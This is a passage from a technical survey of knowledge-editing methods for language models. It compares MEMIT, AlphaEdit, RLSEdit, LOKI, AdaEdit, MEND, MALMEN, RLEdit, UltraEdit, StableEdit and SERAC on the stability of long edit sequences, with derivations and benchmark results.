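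All three methods optimize versions of one objective. Liu and colleagues put a separate weight on each of MEMIT's two terms. The solution becomes that of ROME and EMMET as the weight on new facts goes to infinity, and an AlphaEdit-like projection as the weight on old knowledge does. For single edits, the choice of method may hardly matter. On Llama-3-8B, Yoon and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT both scored 100% on edited CounterFact prompts and 98.05% on rewordings, with neighbourhood scores of 85.7% and 85.6%.

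### Why weights grow over a long sequence

Long sequences do separate these methods, and Liu and colleagues trace the difference to how each update treats the edits before it. Their sequential rule, which reproduces MEMIT's batch solution, is

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}k_ik_i^\top.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the total change to the original weights after $t$ edits, and $r_t$ is the residual measured on those original weights. The bracket subtracts what earlier edits already contribute for the new key, so the update adds only what is missing. The sum in $A_t$ penalizes changes to the outputs for the keys of past edits.

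Leaving out the subtraction gives what Liu and colleagues call history-regularised editing, which includes standard AlphaEdit. Leaving the past keys out of $A_t$ as well gives history-agnostic editing, which is plain MEMIT applied repeatedly. For each rule, they derived an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The last column below gives the results for their one-weight example, which shows that the limits are tight. In this worst case, every key, every residual and $C_0$ equal 1.

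| Sequential rule | Limit on growth after $t$ edits | Growth after 10,000 edits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores history | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | 5,000 |
| Keeps past keys | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1 + \log t)$ | 8.8 |
| Matches the batch solution | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | 1.0 |

$C_k$ and $C_r$ are the maximum key and residual lengths, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C_0$, which corresponds to its least-used direction. The constant $\alpha$ comes from assuming that keys, on average, cover every direction at least somewhat. Each new key then makes $A_t$ larger, so later updates shrink roughly as $1/t$. Summing $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ gives the logarithm.

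Both assumptions have weak points. Keys in LLaMA-3-8B have 14,336 dimensions, so 10,000 edits alone cannot cover every direction, and the limits depend on the preserved keys to cover the rest. The fixed maximum lengths are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that keys and residuals can grow along with the weights, so a model's weights can grow out of control without violating the theorem. The logarithmic limit therefore does not guarantee that AlphaEdit will remain stable. Liu and colleagues' own rule avoids this problem by reading keys and residuals from the original model.

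The results followed the predicted order. Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit under each of the three rules, making 10,000 edits one at a time on models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Editors that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits. Those that kept past keys lasted for thousands, but with MEMIT the model's weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, as its accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences collapsed. This timing fits the theory but does not show that weight growth alone caused the damage.

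### The 10,000-edit test on Qwen3-8B

The version of MEMIT that matches the batch solution declined slowly on Qwen3-8B. All scores are percentages.

| Edits | CounterFact success | Generality | Locality | ZsRE success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 |

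The norm of the first edited layer's weights still rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. A constant limit only rules out unlimited growth.

The 91.3% also depends on the implementation, which keeps running totals and solves again from the original weights at every step. When Liu and colleagues instead updated the weights and the inverse matrix recursively, rounding errors built up and success after 10,000 edits fell to 81.2%. This less accurate version is the one they timed at about 9 hours for 10,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 15 to 18 hours for MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit.

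Generality on CounterFact was already only 54.4% after 1,000 edits, so most of the shortfall did not come from the length of the edit sequence. The method did far better on ZsRE's rewordings.

Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model's top choice is the "original" output. This must mean the true answer in the dataset, which the unedited model seldom ranks first. If it meant the unedited model's own answer, an editor that changed nothing would score 100%. But on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, SERAC left the weights unchanged, failed to make any of its 10,000 CounterFact edits, and scored only 21.6%. GRACE, which also leaves the weights unchanged, got the same score. A locality of 8.8% therefore doesn't mean that the edits changed more than nine out of ten unrelated answers.

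The usual CounterFact test, which compares two probabilities, is much easier to pass. Unedited GPT-J passes it 83.5% of the time, whereas GPT-J with SERAC scores 12.5% under the stricter rule. A prompt such as "Mike Curtis plays in the position of" has many reasonable continuations, so a model may know the position but begin with another word.

On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit with the batch-matching rule scored 20.8%, close to the 21.6% of the editors that left the weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for Qwen3-8B, so we can't tell from their results how much of its original 100% agreement the model lost. Its score did fall from 11.3% to 8.8% between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, which shows some damage, about a fifth of the earlier score.

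### Soft recursive least squares

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, arrived at a similar editor, RLSEdit. After $t$ batches of edits it seeks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \lambda^2\|W - W_0\|^2 + \mu^2\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

The sum covers every edit so far, and the last term protects old knowledge as in MEMIT. The middle term, which is new, discourages any movement away from the original weights, whichever keys it affects. "Soft" means that no term has to reach zero. The batch-matching rule of Liu and colleagues solves the same objective without the middle term.

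RLSEdit stores the inverse of the summed key matrix and updates it after each batch. If each edit supplies one key, a batch of 100 edits requires solving a system of 100 equations, however many edits came before. This recursion resembles the one that lost accuracy to rounding in tests by Liu and colleagues, but 10,000 edits in batches of 100 take only 100 steps.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits in such batches, the scores for edited prompts, rewordings and neighbourhood prompts were as follows.

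| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RLSEdit | 89.9, 72.8, 60.6 | 94.5, 68.6, 73.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8, 58.3, 51.8 | 94.1, 70.3, 75.3 |
| MEMIT | 49.7, 49.2, 51.5 | 53.1, 51.4, 51.5 |

MEMIT's scores are all near the chance level of 50%. RLSEdit scores much higher than AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, but on Qwen2.5-7B AlphaEdit is slightly better on both rewordings and neighbours. RLSEdit also loses earlier edits, with the first 500 on Llama-3-8B scoring only 71.2% at the end of the sequence.

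The penalty on movement accounts for little of the gain. Setting it to zero lowered success on Llama-3-8B from 89.9% to 87.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B did best without it. So most of RLSEdit's advantage over plain MEMIT probably comes from fitting all past edits together, which agrees with the analysis by Liu and colleagues.

### Projecting without a sample of old knowledge

LOKI avoids the long calculation of $C_0$ by finding unused directions in $W$ itself. In Llama-3-8B, $W$ turns a vector of 14,336 numbers into one of 4,096, so at least 10,240 directions have no effect on its output. LOKI trains the model on the new fact by gradient descent, not least squares, and restricts the weight changes to those directions. Its projection is modelled on AlphaEdit's.

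Eskandar and colleagues support this choice with a theorem showing that, under their assumptions, $W$ ignores every direction that no training key used. LOKI's set of directions therefore includes the safe ones, but protecting old knowledge would require every direction in the set to be safe, which the theorem does not show. An old key can have a large component in a direction that $W$ ignores, and once LOKI writes there, that component starts to affect the output.

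Measurements partly support this. In the five layers of Llama-3 that AlphaEdit would edit, the distance between LOKI's directions and AlphaEdit's was 2.4 to 3.2, compared with 3.7 to 5.0 for random directions, so the two sets are related but far from identical.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI scored 0.91 for reliability, 0.87 for generality and 0.88 for locality. AlphaEdit scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.65. When Eskandar and colleagues removed both the projection and the choice of layers for each edit from LOKI, locality was 0.20. Adding back only the projection raised it to 0.85, while choosing layers for each edit improved reliability and generality more than the projection did. The projection therefore limits damage in practice, even though the theorem does not guarantee it. The ZsRE tests stopped at 1,000 edits, so they do not show how well LOKI would work after 10,000.

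### Shrinking each update after the fact

Other researchers keep the editing equation but trim the update it produces before adding it to the model. RECT sets the small entries of the update to zero. PRUNE limits the condition number of the edited matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, which indicates how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs.

In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) measured the growth that such methods try to prevent. In Llama-2-7B, the norm of the layer edited by MEMIT rose from 117 to 122 over the first 100 edits, then to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. They also found that keeping only 20% of the entries in a MEMIT update did not hurt the edits. AdaEdit splits the update into its main components, keeps the largest entries of each, rescales them to their former length and recombines them. It also derives the target values from the feed-forward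 output alone, because values derived this way overlapped less than those based on the layer's whole state.

After 3,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AdaEdit succeeded on 97.3% of edited prompts and AlphaEdit on 97.2%, compared with 76.7% for RECT, 52.8% for PRUNE and 27.5% for MEMIT. Li and Chu report that AdaEdit still performed fairly well at 10,000 edits, when the other methods had declined drastically.

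When Liu and colleagues applied the trimming steps of RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and another method, SPHERE, to a history-agnostic AlphaEdit, however, the model lasted only a few hundred edits longer. Their theory predicts a limited benefit, because halving every update halves the growth rate but leaves growth linear. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, since AdaEdit uses different target values and a different base editor, but they suggest that trimming alone cannot account for AdaEdit's performance at 10,000 edits.

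The baseline results disagree more seriously. Li and Chu report 97.2% for AlphaEdit after 3,000 CounterFact edits, whereas Liu and colleagues saw it fail after about 2,000 on an instruction-tuned version of the same model. On ZsRE, Li and Chu report 92.3% after 3,000 edits, while Eskandar and colleagues report 0.76 after 1,000. Differences in scoring rules and model versions may explain part of this. Until someone reconciles the figures, a new method's lead over AlphaEdit depends heavily on which AlphaEdit results it is compared with.

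### Does a larger batch help?

The two-weight example suggests solving for as many edits together as possible. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best on QAEdit with all edits in one batch and much worse as the batches shrank. Fine-tuning, by contrast, worked best one edit at a time. They suggest that fine-tuning lowers the average error of the batch at the expense of individual edits, while MEMIT finds a target for each fact before combining them.

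Yoon and colleagues reached a different conclusion for MEMIT. They made 4,096 CounterFact edits to one layer of Llama-3-8B, in batches of 1, 64, 256, 1,024 or 4,096. The single batch of 4,096 did worst on edited prompts and rewordings, and batches of 1,024 gave the best overall results. But larger batches damaged neighbouring facts less.

The tuning may have favoured the batch size of 1,024, because Yoon and colleagues chose the preservation constant $\lambda$ at that size and used it for the others, although a batch four times as large puts more new keys into the equation against the same $C_0$. Their tuning results also appear to contain a mistake, since the rows for the two smallest values of $\lambda$ repeat the scores for single edits with MEMIT and ROME to the second decimal. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) has a similar tuning problem. It reports that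 scores generally fall as batches grow, but it tuned one of its editors, a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, at a batch size of 16.

Several batches could also have a real advantage over one. Liu and colleagues also tested MEMIT's own multi-layer procedure. On Qwen3-8B, making 10,000 ZsRE edits in one batch gave 91.3% success, while making them in sequence, with each target value recomputed on the current model, gave 98.3%, probably because later edits could adapt to what earlier ones had changed. On CounterFact the difference was smaller, at 93.8% against 92.1%, and generality was slightly lower.

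These results favour large batches, though not necessarily the largest, for plain MEMIT, which doesn't retain keys from earlier edits. The batch-matching rule should give the same result at any batch size, apart from rounding, if it edits one layer and its targets stay fixed.

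## Training a network to predict the weight change: MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate the weight change from a fixed equation. MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit instead train a hypernetwork on thousands of practice edits to predict the change. Training takes hours, but the hypernetwork then produces each edit in a single step, without the gradient descent that MEMIT runs for every fact.

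### How MEND transforms a gradient

MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For an edit that changes the UK prime minister to Andy Burnham, a step against this gradient makes his name more probable after the edited prompt. But the same step can also change unrelated answers, and it may not change the answer to reworded prompts, so MEND trains a hypernetwork to transform the gradient before using it to update the weights.

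Predicting a weight change from the full gradient is difficult because the network would need so many weights. In a large model, a weight matrix can have $d = 10{,}000$ rows and as many columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a linear network that mapped this gradient to a rank-one update, the simplest kind, would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion.

Mitchell and colleagues avoided this by splitting the gradient into two vectors. Write $u$ for the key, $v = Wu$ for its value, and $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$. For a single token, the chain rule gives

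$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

If $\delta = (3, -1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, for example, the gradient has rows $(6, 3)$ and $(-2, -1)$. Each row is a multiple of $u$, which makes this a rank-one matrix, and the two short vectors determine all of it. The hypernetwork therefore needs only $2d$ inputs. It returns two new vectors, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and MEND changes the weights to

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top,$$

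where $\alpha$ is a step size learned for each layer. For text of several tokens, MEND does this for each token and adds the results.

For any key $k$, the edit changes the output by $-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,(\tilde u^\top k)$, so $\tilde u$ determines which keys the edit affects and $\tilde\delta$ determines how the outputs for those keys change. A good $\tilde u$ would have a large inner product with the keys of rewordings of the edited prompt and a near-zero inner product with the keys of unrelated prompts.

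The hypernetwork has one hidden layer and initially returns its inputs unchanged, so an untrained MEND takes a fine-tuning step. MEND also normalises the hypernetwork's inputs. Mitchell and colleagues tested both choices on text generation with distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights. Edit success fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without the normalisation, and to 0.27 when the hypernetwork started from random weights instead of the identity.

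### Training on rewordings and unrelated prompts

Each training step applies an edit and then tests the edited model on a rewording $x_e'$ with answer $y_e'$ and on a random prompt $x_{loc}$. The loss is

$$L = -0.1\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y_e' \mid x_e') + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big).$$

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rewording. The second, a KL divergence, measures how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on the unrelated prompt. Back-propagating this loss through the edited weights trains the hypernetwork to improve generality and locality directly, whereas MEMIT's equation contains neither rewordings nor final answers.

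Because the unrelated prompts are random, this training does little to prevent an edit from changing answers to closely related questions. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, an edit corrected a small T5 model's answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?", changing it to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but the edited model then also named him as vice president.

For single edits, MEND did better than fine-tuning, though sometimes only slightly. Mitchell and colleagues combined reliability and generality into one success score. On a text-generation task with GPT-J, MEND scored 0.88 and fine-tuning 0.80. MEND also raised perplexity on other text by only 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning. On question answering with the 11-billion-weight T5-XXL, MEND scored 0.89 and fine-tuning 0.87. The earlier hypernetwork of De Cao and colleagues scored 0.04 or less on both tasks.

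### Why summed updates cancel each other

MEND makes many edits at once by computing a separate weight change for each edit and adding the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues tested this on BART-base, a model with 139 million weights, and trained the hypernetwork for the number of edits it would have to make.

| Simultaneous ZsRE edits | Edit success | Loss of accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
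| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 |

Tan and colleagues attribute this decline to a cancellation effect, in which large changes meant for different keys counteract each other. Suppose a two-weight memory should increase its output by 1 for the key $(1, 0)$ and reduce it by 1 for the similar key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The smallest weight changes that make each edit separately are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, -0.6)$. Their sum is $(0.2, -0.6)$, which raises the first output and lowers the second by only 0.2 each, instead of 1.

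MALMEN keeps MEND's hypernetwork but changes how it combines the results. Let $S_j$ be the weight change that the hypernetwork proposes for token $j$, whose key is $u_j$. On its own, that change would move the token's value by $d_j = S_ju_j$. MALMEN treats $d_j$ as a request, collects all the keys in a matrix $U$ and all the requests in a matrix $D$, and looks for one shift $S$ that meets the requests as closely as possible:

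$$\min_S\; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2.$$

The solution is

$$S^* = DU^\top(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, which MALMEN learns during training, limits the size of the shift. In the two-weight example, the result depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

| How the edits are combined | Weight change | First key (wanted +1) | Second key (wanted −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.20 | −0.20 |
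| MALMEN's formula, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.67, −2.00) | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| MALMEN's formula, $\lambda$ near 0 | (1, −3) | +1.00 | −1.00 |

MEMIT's formula has the same form, with the old-knowledge matrix $C_0$ in place of $\lambda I$. MALMEN's formula contains no information about old keys, so only the hypernetwork's training can protect other knowledge.

Tan and colleagues tested the new formula by putting MEND's summation back into MALMEN. With 512 ZsRE edits to GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, reliability fell from 99.7% to 52.2% and generality from 96.1% to 50.7%, while locality hardly changed. The gap between the value changes the hypernetwork specified and those the combined shift produced was about a thousand times smaller with the least-squares formula. Setting $\lambda$ to zero made the method fail completely, because the keys of 512 facts do not cover every direction, so the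 matrix has no inverse.

### Splitting back-propagation to save memory

Training a hypernetwork on thousands of simultaneous edits requires a lot of memory. Ordinary back-propagation runs through the hypernetwork and the language model together and stores the intermediate results of both. The hypernetwork processes one pair of vectors for every token in every edited layer, so the memory it needs grows with the number of edits.

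MALMEN breaks the chain at the edited weights:

1. It runs the hypernetwork without storing intermediate results and applies the combined shift to the language model.
2. It feeds the rewordings and unrelated prompts through the edited model in small batches and adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to each edited weight matrix. This gradient has the same size whether there are ten edits or ten thousand.
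3. It multiplies that gradient by $(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}u_j$ to find how the loss depends on each requested value change $d_j$.
4. It runs the hypernetwork again, also in small batches, and back-propagates those values into it.

The final gradient is the same as the one from ordinary back-propagation, but neither network ever has to process all the edits at once.

### Tests with up to 16,384 simultaneous edits

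Tan and colleagues tested MALMEN on four models. FEVER, the dataset for the first, asks whether a claim is true or false.

| Model | Weights | Dataset | Simultaneous edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | FEVER | 16 to 4,096 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | ZsRE | 64 to 4,096 |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | ZsRE | 256 to 16,384 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | ZsRE | 32 to 16,384 |

On the two small models, MALMEN could make more than ten times as many edits as MEND with similar scores. On GPT-J it could make more than a hundred times as many, and it also outperformed MEMIT. With 8,192 edits to GPT-J, it scored 99.7% for reliability and 92.8% for generality. Its locality on the two larger models was sometimes lower than the best competitor's, but by less than two percentage points.

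The comparison with MEND is reasonably fair. Other researchers had trained MEND to make one edit and then tested it on thousands, whereas Tan and colleagues trained and tuned it for simultaneous edits and gave it a similar memory-saving procedure. The comparison with MEMIT favours MALMEN more, because MALMEN's hypernetwork was trained on ZsRE's training set, which has 244,173 questions in the same style as the test questions, and MEMIT has no such training. MALMEN's lead may therefore be smaller on facts that look different from its training data. MALMEN also failed when a question reversed the fact, as in "Of what country is Paris the capital?".

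The best choice of tokens for MALMEN depends on scale. In GPT-J, MALMEN changes the second matrix of the feed-forward layer in the last six blocks and uses only the tokens that output the answer. When Tan and colleagues used every token instead, reliability rose from 93.0% to 97.0% on BERT-base with 512 edits. But on GPT-J with 8,192 edits, reliability fell to 94.0% and generality to 85.5%.

### Why a trained hypernetwork fails in a sequence

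Tan and colleagues built MALMEN for simultaneous rather than sequential edits. Its hypernetwork learns from the gradients of the original model, and every edit changes the weights that produce those gradients. After a few updates, the hypernetwork is working on a model it was not trained for. They expected it to need retraining at that point, so they chose to make many edits in one large batch for each training run.

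Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, tested MALMEN and MEND on sequential edits. After 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in 400 batches of 20, MALMEN's reliability was 9.9% and MEND's was zero. Retraining MALMEN's hypernetwork after every third batch raised reliability only to 12.2%.

Outdated training is therefore probably only part of the problem. Retraining the hypernetwork still uses isolated batches, so the loss does not penalise updates that overwrite earlier edits or whose small harm builds up over a hundred repetitions. The failure also depends on the model and the task. On Gemma-2-9B, MALMEN reached 46.6% in the same ZsRE test and 94.6% on FEVER.

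### How RLEdit practises on whole sequences

RLEdit trains the hypernetwork on sequences of edits, so that it learns to update models that its own earlier updates have changed. Starting from the original model, RLEdit computes the gradient on the first batch, applies the hypernetwork's update and measures the loss. It then computes the gradient for the next batch on the edited model and continues in the same way to the end of the sequence. It adjusts the hypernetwork only after the last step, using the total loss from all the steps, and then starts again.

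The loss at each step has three parts. The first is MEND's loss, which tests the edit on a reworded prompt and an unrelated one. The answer to the unrelated prompt is always compared with the original model's, so gradual drift raises the loss. The second part, which Li and colleagues call memory backtracking, repeats this test for the previous ten steps. A step $i$ places back has a weight of $0.95^i$, so the oldest counts for about 60% of its full value. The third part penalises the squared size of the update.

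Li and colleagues present this as reinforcement learning, with the hypernetwork as the agent, its update as the action and the negative loss as the reward. But their training algorithm back-propagates the total reward directly into the hypernetwork, so it looks much like ordinary training over a longer chain of steps.

Training on sequences of edits accounts for nearly all of RLEdit's success. After 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, reliability was 88.7% with sequence training and 0.6% without it. Removing memory backtracking left reliability the same and lowered generality from 83.9% to 81.2%. Li and colleagues consider backtracking a key reason why RLEdit still works after 10,000 edits, but they removed it only in tests with 2,000 edits, which are too short to confirm this.

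### RLEdit's results on Llama-3-8B

In longer tests, Li and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The table gives reliability, generality and locality on ZsRE as percentages.

| Edits | RLEdit | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.7, 83.9, 47.6 | 94.5, 91.1, 32.6 |
| 5,000 | 85.5, 80.7, 43.4 | 93.8, 88.7, 31.7 |
| 10,000 | 86.5, 83.1, 42.0 | 89.6, 86.8, 31.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.8, 85.1, 41.0 | 84.4, 78.3, 28.5 |
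| 20,000 | 91.4, 89.9, 42.0 | 77.7, 70.0, 28.0 |

AlphaEdit had higher reliability and generality up to 10,000 edits, then declined and fell behind RLEdit. RLEdit had higher locality throughout. The locality score seems to measure agreement with the dataset's answers, because the unedited model scored only 38.9% in a later paper with similar tests. RLEdit's 47.6% after 2,000 edits would then mean that editing made the model better at unrelated questions. This may be because thousands of short question-answer pairs also teach a model to give short answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a similar explanation when their edits did almost no measurable damage to T5.

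On CounterFact, RLEdit did much worse than AlphaEdit on reworded prompts. After 2,000 edits, its generality was 62.4%, compared with 94.2% for AlphaEdit. After 10,000 edits, RLEdit scored 62.3% and AlphaEdit 75.3%. Guessing gives about 50% on this test. CounterFact was too small for longer runs because RLEdit needs about half of it for training.

These runs change the weights only 150 times, because they make the 15,000 edits in batches of 100. Li and colleagues found that training became unstable and often failed to converge when updates were very frequent, so the results don't show that RLEdit could make 15,000 edits one at a time.

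### Why scores can rise as edits accumulate

RLEdit's reliability on ZsRE rose from 85.5% after 5,000 edits to 91.4% after 20,000, although a longer sequence should be harder. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *EMSEdit*, saw a similar rise and suggested that the extra training data caused it, because RLEdit's usual set-up trains the hypernetwork on as many examples as there are edits in the test. To check this, they made 1,000 simultaneous edits with a hypernetwork trained for progressively fewer steps. Scores fell as the training data shrank, most sharply when only one batch was left.

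Their own editor, EMSEdit, is meant for cases where training data is scarce. It takes several gradient steps on each edit instead of one, so the hypernetwork can learn more from each example. Two steps gave the best overall results. More steps reduced locality, and beyond a certain number the edits failed altogether. EMSEdit also replaces the KL term with a penalty on the size of the weight change, because computing the KL term took 43.2% of the training time in their mini-batch sequences.

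Early edits also help UltraEdit, a 2025 method with no hypernetwork to train, so training data cannot explain the benefit there. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what UltraEdit and RLEdit have in common and found that both normalise their inputs with statistics collected over the whole sequence of edits. They call this lifelong normalisation.

For each edit, both methods join the key $u$ and the value gradient $\delta$ into one vector $z$. They subtract the running mean $m_t$ of all such vectors so far and divide each entry by its running standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

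$$\hat z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}(\bar z_t - m_{t-1}).$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the mean of the current batch, $n_t$ is its size and $N_t$ is the number of edits so far. RLEdit passes the normalised vectors to its hypernetwork. UltraEdit sets the desired value change directly to $-\gamma\|\hat u\|^2\hat\delta$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size, and combines the desired changes with the same least-squares formula as MALMEN.

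### Testing the effect of early edits

Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 batches, then measured performance on the second half. They compared this with a run that made only those edits, starting from the original model. With both RLEdit and UltraEdit, the later edits worked better when they followed the earlier ones. The same was true of MALMEN, which also normalises its inputs, in a run of 2,000 edits.

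Their explanation is that the gradients of different edits share a common part, and that the editor needs many examples to estimate it. Suppose four edits have gradients $(5, 1, 0)$, $(5, -1, 0)$, $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$. The first and third point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. After subtracting the mean, $(5, 0, 0)$, they become $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which are at right angles, so the two edits no longer change the outputs in a shared direction.

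According to Ma and colleagues, this creates a loop. Accurate statistics keep updates small and prevent them from interfering with each other. Small updates change the model, and therefore its gradients, only slightly, so the old statistics remain useful for the next batch. In their analysis, $r$ earlier batches of $n$ edits act like $rn$ extra samples, so later edits start with a smaller estimation error.

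The proof assumes that the gradient distribution shifts less and less as editing continues. Nobody can observe that distribution directly, so Ma and colleagues tracked the running estimates and found that they soon settled. This is weak evidence, because a running mean over equal batches moves only $1/t$ of the way towards the latest batch at step $t$. Its movements would shrink even if the true distribution kept shifting.

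The direct measurements are more convincing. On GPT-J, successive updates from UltraEdit were nearly at right angles to each other, and removing the normalisation made them overlap much more. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit's updates stayed within a limited size, while AlphaEdit's grew steadily. The total change can still grow when each update is limited, but how fast it grows depends heavily on the updates' directions. If 200 updates of equal size are at right angles to each other, they add up to about 14 times the size of one, compared with 200 times if they all point the same way.

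### Warming up the statistics

Ma and colleagues used this explanation to design StableEdit, a version of UltraEdit with two additions. It makes some warm-up edits before the real sequence begins, and it uses full whitening, which removes correlations between the entries of the gradient as well as scaling each one. They then tested the method on Mistral-7B with each component removed in turn, using 20,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata.

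| Version | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableEdit | 78.9 | 72.6 | 47.4 |
| Without warm-up | 77.0 | 71.1 | 46.8 |
| Without full whitening | 75.1 | 69.6 | 45.5 |
| Without any normalisation | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |
| Unedited Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

The warm-up improved reliability by only two points, so a better start makes a small difference over a long sequence. The warm-up edits need not resemble the later ones. When Ma and colleagues warmed up StableEdit on false medical facts, its reliability on ZsRE was 87.6%, compared with 87.4% after a warm-up on ZsRE questions. They also tried a warm-up that collected statistics without changing any weights, and concluded that the statistics account for most of the benefit. This makes it less likely that early edits help merely by teaching the model how to answer the test questions.

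Without normalisation, the edited model's scores match those of the unedited model almost exactly. The edits had no effect and did not damage the model, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a dramatic collapse. The weights probably barely moved because StableEdit's step size is one millionth on this model and the raw gradients are small. A larger step size might have made some of the edits work. The experiment therefore shows that StableEdit needs its gradients rescaled, but not how much it helps to track them over time.

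Normalisation alone does not make a hypernetwork suitable for long sequences. The next table gives reliability, generality and locality after 20,000 ZsRE edits in batches of 100.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8, 35.8, 38.9 | 44.5, 43.6, 48.1 |
| MALMEN | 3.9, 3.1, 0.3 | 1.2, 1.1, 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 91.1, 89.6, 41.4 | 71.6, 67.6, 30.7 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1, 87.4, 49.5 | 85.3, 80.8, 47.4 |
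| StableEdit | 90.6, 88.4, 48.2 | 87.4, 82.9, 50.3 |

MALMEN failed despite its normalisation because its hypernetwork was not trained on edited models. RLEdit's was, yet UltraEdit, which has no trained network, did about as well as RLEdit on Llama and much better on Mistral. For sequential ZsRE edits, most of the benefit seems to come from normalised gradients and the least-squares formula, with a hypernetwork adding little even when its training suits the task.

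The methods without a hypernetwork also kept working over much longer sequences. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StableEdit's reliability was 72.4% and UltraEdit's 69.0%, compared with 24.9% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, UltraEdit's scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's were much steadier. Ma and colleagues also ran RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit for two million edits on another dataset, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and none collapsed.

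## Keeping edits as text: SERAC and IKE

Every editor described so far rewrites the model's weights, so a new edit can disturb old knowledge and earlier edits. SERAC and IKE leave the weights unchanged and store each edit as text. This avoids interference inside the network, but the editor has to find the edit relevant to a query and get a model to answer from it.

### How SERAC answers a query

SERAC surrounds an unchanged base model with three parts:

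- The cache stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK prime minister? Andy Burnham".
- The scope classifier estimates the probability that a query falls within the scope of a given edit.
- The counterfactual model is a small language model that reads an edit and a query together and answers as if the edit were true.

When a query arrives, the classifier scores every cached edit against it, and SERAC picks the edit with the highest score. If that score is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers. Otherwise the base model answers as if nobody had made any edits. With $z_i$ for a cached edit, $g$ for the classifier, $h$ for the counterfactual model and $f$ for the base model, the rule is

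$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, g(z_i, x).$$

For the query "Andy Burnham is the PM of where?", a good classifier gives the prime minister edit a high score, and the counterfactual model must then infer "the UK" from the edit. For "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?", the score should stay below 0.5.

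Mitchell and colleagues built the classifier in two ways. The simpler version turns the edit and the query into separate vectors and treats the negative squared distance between them as the log of the probability, so a query passes the threshold when the squared distance is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The other version processes the edit and the query together, which is more accurate but requires running the network again for every cached edit.

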